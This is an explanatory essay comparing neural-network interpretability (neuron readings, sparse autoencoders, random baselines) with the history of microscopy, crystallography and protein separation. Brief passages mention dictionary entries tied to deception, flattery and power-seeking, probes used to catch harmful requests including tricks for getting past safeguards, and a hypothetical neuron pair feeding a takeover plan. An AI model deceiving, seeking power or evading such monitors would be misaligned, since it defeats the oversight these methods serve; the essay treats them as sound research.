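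Animal cells were also hard to see because they are transparent and have no thick walls. Stains eventually made them easy to see, but biologists did not use stains widely until the 1850s and 1860s, so stains cannot explain the timing of the cell theory. The cell nucleus was more important. Robert Brown named it in 1831, after finding it in plant cells with a fairly old-fashioned single-lens microscope. When Schleiden told Schwann about the nuclei of plant cells, Schwann remembered seeing something similar in animal tissue. Schwann had better lenses than Hooke, but he also knew to look for nuclei, and he used them to identify animal cells that did not look much like plant cells.

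Unlike a light microscope, which can blur an image, a computer records every neuron activation exactly. When researchers misread a neuron, it is usually because they chose the examples poorly or misdescribed what the examples have in common. The longest-running argument about any single neuron is over this kind of mistake.

### The cat and car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that it also fires for cat legs. They considered whether the images had something in common and decided that they did not, because feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The neuron became the standard example of a network packing unrelated things together.

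Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, withdrew this reading in October 2026, when he was at the AI startup Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage about the neuron 4e:55 on his blog, thezvi. Cammarata writes that he had seen the grid of the neuron's top images hundreds of times, but had never spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show. When he did, he saw a V shape.

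A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These examples are good evidence that the neuron responds to a V shape, because they are neither cats nor cars.

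But the optimized images also contained whiskers and shiny metal, which would not help activate a neuron that detected only V shapes. A V is also easier to see in faces and car fronts than in furry legs. Head Topics reports that on October 30 Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that the neuron detects only one simple feature.

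Cammarata also withdraws the car circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature this way, some later neuron would have to recover it by combining the dog neurons' activations, as the later neuron does for baseball in the two-neuron example. Cammarata says that no neuron in InceptionV1 does this. He also says that the car circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another.

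He blames the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers mainly on its architecture, and he thinks weak tools made it look worse. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smallest had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of room, the smallest versions should have had the most jumbled neurons instead.

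To explain the remaining oddities, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about another neuron, which fired mostly for "pr" but also for some encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words beginning with "pr".

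A determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. A V shape suggested after looking at the pictures is therefore only a guess until it correctly predicts which new pictures will excite the neuron. Useful tests would be drawings of plain V shapes and photographs of cats and cars from angles that hide the V.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which researchers often confuse. In the language model GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all add their outputs to the same list of 1,600 numbers at each position. That list has room for only 1,600 perpendicular directions, so the outputs must overlap however clear each neuron's meaning is.

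### What the percentages measure

Cammarata's case about language models relies heavily on a contrast with 2023, when he was at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a project that used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 looked at how strongly a neuron fired on various pieces of text and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on text, and a program scored the guesses against the real values. Over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% that Cammarata cites, or roughly 5,200 neurons, comes from what he calls the project's most generous measure. GPT-4 caused some of the failures, since OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations.

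Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A sample of 500 should be accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%, but a change in the standard might explain much of it. A neuron with one main meaning and some weaker responses could meet the new standard, but in 2023 the weaker responses could have weakened the match between its explanation and its activations.

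The figure of about 90% comes from preliminary audits of a different model, Qwen3-32B, and is a share of poles, not of neurons. A neuron in this model computes two numbers and multiplies them, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole, and each pole can have its own job. Suppose a neuron had large positive activations for French and large negative ones for tax law. An audit would count two poles with one main job each, although the neuron has two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Cammarata classifies about another 7% of poles as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood.

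| Result | Model and sample | Unit | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neuron | GPT-4's explanation predicts activations well enough |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | Neuron | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | Pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The last two figures also depend on how far down the list of activations an auditor looks. According to Cammarata's notes on the audit, Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count as the same job is a matter of judgment. Cammarata says the exact score matters little to him and he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. Mowshowitz, who admires the work, says it does not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

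Researchers had counted readable neurons before 2023. In 2021 OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported that most neurons in one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, were readily interpretable with dataset examples and feature visualization. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the superhero Spider-Man. That count also depended on treating related things as one concept.

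### Testing descriptions by prediction

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on November 10, 2026, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model whose neurons are divided into groups called experts, only some of which are used for each token. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper is not an independent check on his essay.

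To test how much of a neuron's activity matters, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so an explanation of these extremes covers most of what the neuron does. However, a small average rise in loss over a lot of ordinary text could hide a large change in a few unusual cases.

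They then studied what each neuron does when it fires strongly by tracing which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later ones used the output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

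This part of the paper includes baselines that use random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. These baselines are essential because a grouping method can find a few neat clusters in almost any data. If random mixtures had as few modes as real neurons, the result would reflect the method more than the neurons.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them in English, which the researchers tested in three ways:

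- **Detection.** A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired at best.
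- **Synthesis.** Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell apart from random text than from a passage about Utah. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron will fire in only 16% of the passages flagged. Simulation is harder to pass by luck, because the guesses have to work inside the model. These tests answer the worry about finding patterns after the fact, at least for strong activations, because a vague or invented description wouldn't predict much.

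Partial support also came from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention that name.

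A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down by its activation. If it served two unrelated purposes with the same sign, it would tend to add both concepts whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They identified the concepts with the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that translates an intermediate activation into the words it tends to make the model output later. A concept with no obvious word for it would be harder to find this way.

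### The objections

The essay drew extravagant praise, including from OpenAI employees, one of whom suggested that people may remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The October 30 revision gives him some support on the cat and car neuron, since a neuron that detects cats and cars by their shared V shape still detects both.

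His other objection is harder to answer. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Tigges and colleagues do trace connections between neurons, but they still haven't shown that descriptions of single neurons together explain what a model will do.

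Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center similarly wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how the model adds two numbers or what makes it refuse a request.

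Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. That was fair in October, when the figures for language models were preliminary, but it is less fair after the November papers, which report measurements that others can try to repeat. Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was not a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

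### A better lens or a new idea

The first reason Cammarata lists for why a neuron might look polysemantic is bad tools, which he compares to an inadequate lens or microscope. This is persuasive for language models. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs partly because the tool for reading it used only the preceding text and not the next word, which was often "boat". The tests by Tigges and colleagues also rely on AI agents that can experiment on one neuron after another, which would have taken people far too long.

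According to Head Topics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in the cat and car neuron's images in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. He was looking at the same grid of images as before, but he asked a different question. He now recommends trying to describe a neuron without naming any group of objects. Schwann similarly began to look for nuclei instead of cell walls, although he also had a better microscope.

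When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, he changed the specimen rather than improving the lens or introducing a new idea. Biologists do the same when they choose an organism because it is transparent. The choice is sensible, but findings about a transparent organism don't automatically apply to opaque ones. The late layers still come out messy when Cammarata retrains the original architecture, and he bases his belief that they were never knotted on the neurons he has followed through training.

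## Sparse autoencoders, compared with X-ray crystallography

Many researchers who struggled to interpret neurons in the early 2020s decided that neurons were the wrong units. To find better ones, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Two groups independently applied the method to language models, and both presented it as a way around polysemantic neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used it to analyze a very small model at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published their work as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

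Three years before these results, Olah and colleagues cited X-ray crystallography as a precedent for interpretability in general. They did not suggest the closer similarity to sparse autoencoders, which is in the reasoning. With both methods, many possible structures fit the data, and researchers choose one by assuming something about what the structure is like.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

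An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation *x* (a list with one number for each neuron) and calculates a strength for each dictionary entry:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is a list of weights, *cᵢ* is a constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

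*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Each *dᵢ* is a unit-length direction in the space of activations, and *b* is a baseline that is the same for every input. The directions make up the dictionary. Papers usually call its entries features, but "entry" is the safer word because the main dispute about the method is whether an entry matches anything the model itself represents.

Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss:

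loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the squared error between the activation *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total strength of the active entries. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than neurons could reproduce an activation in infinitely many ways, with hundreds of entries active at once. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every *dᵢ* longer and every *fᵢ* smaller.

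The penalty also distorts the strengths. If λ is 0.1 and an entry's true strength is 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate is 0.95. A later design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest entries for each input.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm because they worried that a more powerful one might recover information from the activations that the model cannot use. No known method can quickly find the sparsest combination of entries in every case, and the model certainly isn't doing so. An autoencoder is built much like the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as they are at separating overlapping features.

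### A dictionary with three entries

The two-neuron network with features for French, tax law and baseball makes a convenient test, because we already know the right answer. The three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With *b* set to zero, this encoder works:

- French = ReLU(*x*₁ − ¾*x*₂)
- Tax law = ReLU(*x*₂ − ⁴⁄₃*x*₁)
- Baseball = ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 4)

For the activation (0.6, 0.8), the first two strengths are zero and the third is 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1. The decoder multiplies the baseball direction by 1 and gets the activation back exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1.

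French at strength 0.6 and tax law at strength 0.8 would also reproduce the activation exactly, but those strengths add up to 1.4, so the loss would be 0.14. Training therefore favors the baseball reading, which is correct if the text is about baseball but wrong if it is a French text about tax law. This preference comes entirely from the assumption that few features are active at once.

The dictionary is also open to doubt. Dictionary B is the same as the one above, dictionary A, except that its third direction is (0.8, 0.6). The table shows how each dictionary can reproduce four activations exactly with the smallest total strength.

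| Activation | Dictionary A | Total | Dictionary B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | French 1 | 1 | French 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Tax law 1 | 1 | Tax law 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Third entry 1 | 1 | Third entry 0.75, tax law 0.35 | 1.1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Third entry 0.75, French 0.35 | 1.1 | Third entry 1 | 1 |

If the data contain only the first three activations, the total loss is 0.30 for dictionary A and 0.31 for dictionary B. If the data also contain the fourth, and it is as common as the others, the total is 0.41 for both. Someone who trained dictionary B would report that the tax law entry also responds weakly to baseball, and could not detect the mistake from the loss.

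*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition under which the strengths are unique for a given dictionary. It uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, an activation has at most one exact decomposition with *m* or fewer active entries. Dictionary A has a spark of 3, since no two of its directions are parallel but any three directions in a plane are dependent. That guarantees uniqueness with one active entry but not with two, which is why baseball and French tax law can collide. Proving that the dictionary itself is unique takes much stronger assumptions. The condition also applies only to exact decompositions, and autoencoders trained on real models don't reconstruct activations exactly.

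### How crystallographers recover a structure

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms, so the density of its electrons, which scatter the X-rays, repeats too. Any repeating density is a sum of waves, and each spot on the detector corresponds to one of these waves. The spot's brightness gives the square of the wave's height, but the detector doesn't record the wave's phase, which is the position of its peaks, and neither did Franklin's film. Crystallographers call this the phase problem.

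Consider a one-dimensional crystal with an average density of 1.5 and two waves of height 1. One wave fits into the repeating unit once and the other fits twice. If *x* is the position within the unit, from 0 to 1, two of the possible densities are:

*ρ*₁ = 1.5 + cos 2π*x* + cos 4π*x*

*ρ*₂ = 1.5 + cos 2π*x* − cos 4π*x*

The minus sign shifts the second wave by half its length and leaves the brightness of both spots unchanged.

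| Position | *ρ*₁ | *ρ*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| ¼ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ½ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| ¾ | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The first crystal has one large peak and one small one, while the second has two equal peaks in other places. Both fit the data equally well, but the second would require negative electron density, which is impossible. The crystallographer can therefore rule it out using a fact that is not in the data.

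Real crystals have thousands of waves, whose phases can take any value. For small molecules, it is usually enough to also assume that the electrons are concentrated in separate atoms. In the 1950s Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle worked out how these assumptions restrict the phases, and shared the 1985 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Proteins have too many atoms for this approach to work easily. In the 1950s Max Perutz's group attached heavy atoms to hemoglobin and got information about the phases from how the spots changed. Crystallographers now often borrow starting phases from a similar protein or a predicted structure. This is risky because a map made with borrowed phases tends to look like the model they came from, even where that model is wrong.

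### The R factor and the free R factor

After building a model of the atoms, a crystallographer calculates the wave heights that it would produce and compares them with the heights from the experiment. The R factor is the total disagreement as a share of the total height:

R = Σ | *F*(observed) − *F*(calculated) | / Σ *F*(observed)

If the observed heights are 10, 6 and 4 and the model gives 9, 7 and 4, then R is 2/20, or 0.10. A good protein model often has an R factor near 0.2. Atoms placed at random in a typical protein crystal give an R factor of about 0.59.

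A low R factor can be misleading because the crystallographer adjusts the model to reduce it. With enough adjustable numbers, even a bad model will fit the data. In 1992 Axel Brünger proposed setting aside a random share of the spots, typically 5–10%, and never using them to adjust the model. The R factor for these spots is called the free R factor. In the 1990s Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones deliberately traced the chain of a protein backwards through its density map and still brought the R factor down to about 0.21. The free R factor was about 0.62, no better than for randomly placed atoms.

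### What is missing in each case

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder don't face crystallography's phase problem, because they already have every number in the activation, but they lack a good reason to prefer one way of dividing the activation up.

This difference affects how well held-out data can check the result. Crystallographers set aside some diffraction spots, and a badly placed atom leads to wrong predictions about them. Researchers also test dictionaries on activations left out of training, but a badly placed direction may cause no error because other entries can make up for it. In the two-neuron example, both dictionaries can reproduce any new activation with positive coordinates exactly, so held-out data can't show which dictionary is right.

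The closest equivalent to the free R factor uses a different kind of held-out evidence, the effect of the activations on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's training uses only the activations and ignores this effect. If an entry that fires on Arabic text also makes the model more likely to write Arabic, that is real evidence that the entry has something to do with how the model works, since training did not aim for this agreement. A mixture of two related features could pass the same test, so the result does not show that the entry is a basic unit.

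Crystallographers can also rely on chemistry, because they know how long the bonds between atoms should be and which groups of atoms can occur. In 1961 John Kendrew's group compared the amino acids they could identify in their X-ray map of myoglobin with results from chemists who were sequencing the protein independently. Nobody has an independent list of the concepts in a language model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers can't test whether a dictionary has recovered the true concepts without access to them. They can test whether two training runs give the same dictionary, but such agreement is necessary rather than sufficient, since both runs can make the same mistake.

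### Another comparison: separating mixtures

A sparse autoencoder also resembles the methods biochemists use to separate mixtures, and its purpose is closer to theirs than to that of crystallography. It takes a mixed activation and gives the amount of each component.

In the 1920s Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through it. How fast they sink depends mainly on their mass and shape. Many chemists at the time thought proteins were loose clusters of no fixed size. Svedberg found that hemoglobin molecules all had about the same mass, roughly 67,000 times that of a hydrogen atom. Although the ultracentrifuge separated proteins well, he later claimed, wrongly, that their masses were all multiples of a single unit.

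Electrophoresis instead uses an electric field to separate proteins, which move at different speeds depending on their charge, size and shape. In 1937 Arne Tiselius used it to separate blood serum into albumin and three groups of globulins, which he called alpha, beta and gamma. Later versions split these groups into many more proteins. Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries often split features in a similar way.

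For electrophoresis, though, the splitting has a natural end, when each band contains one kind of molecule. A biochemist can also collect a band and put it in an ultracentrifuge, which separates molecules by a different property. If the sample still behaves as a single substance, it is probably close to pure. Researchers can't yet check a dictionary entry this way, because training another autoencoder relies on the same assumption. They want the method to work like electrophoresis, but the way it gets its answers is closer to crystallography.

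### The results of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 entries. One of these entries responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. That share rises to 98% when the entry is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is most weakly active. The researchers searched each neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one, so someone reading neurons would almost certainly have missed the feature.

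They also trained a second model from different random weights. Its dictionary contained an Arabic entry whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic entry from the first model. When they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

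The smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 entries had three. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers eventually noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. On a very small scale, this fits Dyson's definition of a tool-driven revolution, which requires a discovery that then needs explaining.

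At the time, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

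Many entries were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded both to insecure code and to discussions of it. Turning an entry up changed what the model wrote. Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with the bridge entry turned up, and it kept mentioning the bridge. The researchers also found entries related to deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, but warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without actually lying.

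About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% for the middle one and 2% for the smallest. The largest had eight times as many entries as the middle dictionary but only about four times as many working ones, roughly 11.7 million against 2.7 million. Templeton and colleagues said they had no gold standard for judging whether a dictionary was good. They used the training loss as a stand-in, which is a bit like publishing a protein structure with only an ordinary R factor.

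### Dictionaries that change with size

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which the method would return if the dictionary were large enough. Smaller dictionaries would then summarize the ideal one. The team had already seen that the relationship between dictionaries of different sizes was more complicated than a branching tree, since some entries merged as others split.

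Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an entry improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it must have added missing information. In the dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary reconstructed text containing that phrase poorly, so its entries were not just coarser versions of the larger one's.

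The penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). Two entries, one for "blue" and one for "square", can reproduce this with a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between the "blue" and "square" directions, needs a strength of only 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, a large dictionary can therefore get a lower penalty by using nine entries for the combinations instead of six for the individual colors and shapes.

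Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 entries, a language model was given descriptions of an entry's parts and had to pick the original entry from five choices. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

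This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more basic, because the second autoencoder also assumes sparsity and accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. A model might well represent Einstein as one thing. The experiments also covered only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

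Dictionaries can differ even when their size stays the same. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three autoencoders from different random starting points on each of several networks that solve physics equations. After matching entries across runs as closely as possible, it reports an average similarity of about 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. More encouragingly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the entries that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other entries mostly respond to rare details of wording. They differ from run to run, but as a group they span much the same region of activation space, just as different pairs of axes can cover the same map.

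A closer fit can also make a dictionary less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entries in TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that were active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising the number of entries allowed per token from 32 to 128 improved the reconstructions, but the chance that a rare entry stayed active fell from about 65% to 50%. Changing the size of the dictionary made little difference. Many rare entries only just rank within the top *k*, so a small change in wording pushes them out. In crystallography, an R factor can also fall while the model gets worse. However, some rare entries may stand for particular words, and those should become inactive when the words change.

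### Google DeepMind's negative results

These doubts would matter less if the dictionaries were useful in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious safety work later, they should already do something that simpler methods could not.

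The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The usual method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples, here about 4,000 prompts. The team compared this kind of probe with probes that could use only a few dictionary entries. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to the most important concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including new tricks for getting past safeguards and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

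The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 entries fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

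The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless. The team had used the dictionaries to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and cleaned up the data before running the comparison. Its conclusion also rested on other groups' work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that adding the method to a set of simpler probes brought no consistent improvement. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that repeatedly fooled the researchers, then disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative.

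In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the contest was unfair. A linear probe gets labeled examples of a concept that people have defined, so it should be very good at finding that concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder gets no labels and is meant to find the concepts the model uses. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from people's (the commenter called it "schmarmful"), the autoencoder could describe the model correctly and still do worse than the probe. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether the autoencoder describes the model. But a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs people's definition of harm, and the linear probe did better at that job.

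The interpretability researcher Sam Marks defended a more specific use. He and his colleagues used dictionary entries to find and remove the use of gender in a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They did this without labeled examples that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe needs. Marks admitted that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which weakens the evidence. He also said that people who had hoped for a complete and highly accurate account of a model's concepts probably did have to change their minds.

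### The method in 2026

Work on sparse autoencoders has continued with more modest aims. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites recent papers that use the method to improve how language models handle misleading search results. Other research still examines its faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares it with random baselines. Arora and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons. Huang and colleagues take this as a warning that a learned dictionary is not always the only faithful basis for analysis.

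The essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that researchers have overreacted. The author says the dictionaries never helped with his own research and still account for only about 80% of the variation in activations. But many of the entries are interpretable, and he considers the method the best attempt so far to find the concepts inside a language model. He also describes how researchers can work with an imperfect dictionary by adding an "error" term for whatever it fails to reconstruct, then checking whether the behavior they are studying depends on that term. If it does, the dictionary has missed something important. Crystallographers similarly look for missing atoms by mapping the difference between the observed data and their model.

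Other defenders have stopped looking for the true features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in dictionaries, cites a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns". One reply to Smith and colleagues had made the same case a year earlier by comparing the method to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. These algorithms often help with a first look at unfamiliar data, though they often draw the boundaries in odd places. A dictionary can serve this purpose without being the only correct one, as long as researchers test the ideas they get from it in some other way. But it also has to lead them to things they would not have found more easily by reading the model's output, and the commenter thought it was still unclear whether it does.

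## Random baselines, compared with the electron microscope's false organelle

A sparse autoencoder can give a researcher thousands of readable features. These may be real parts of the model, or they may be what the method would produce from almost any network that processes ordinary text. To check, researchers use random baselines, in which they replace the model, or part of the tool, with random numbers and see whether they still get the same result. Biologists faced a similar question about the mesosome, a structure they saw in electron micrographs of bacteria for about twenty years before concluding that the chemicals they used to prepare the samples had produced it.

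### The mesosome

An electron microscope uses a beam of electrons instead of light and shows much finer detail than a light microscope. The beam needs a vacuum, so biologists have to prepare cells before viewing them. In the standard method of the 1950s and 1960s, they fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide, which kills and preserves them, replaced the water with plastic, and cut the resulting block into very thin slices.

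In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw folded membranes inside bacteria that they had prepared with chemicals. Philip Fitz-James found one in the middle of a cell and in 1960 named it the mesosome, or "middle body". Biologists soon proposed functions for mesosomes. Woutera van Iterson thought they might be the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in more complex cells. Antoinette Ryter saw that mesosomes often touched the cell's DNA. In her model, a mesosome anchored the DNA to the membrane and then split in two, separating the two copies before the cell divided.

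In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (2023), Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, describes how he came to doubt this. Around 1967 he began using freeze-fracturing, which needs no chemical fixation. He froze living bacteria, broke the frozen block in a vacuum, coated the broken surface with a thin film of metal and examined the film under the microscope. He concluded that these cells contained no mesosomes. When he fixed bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared.

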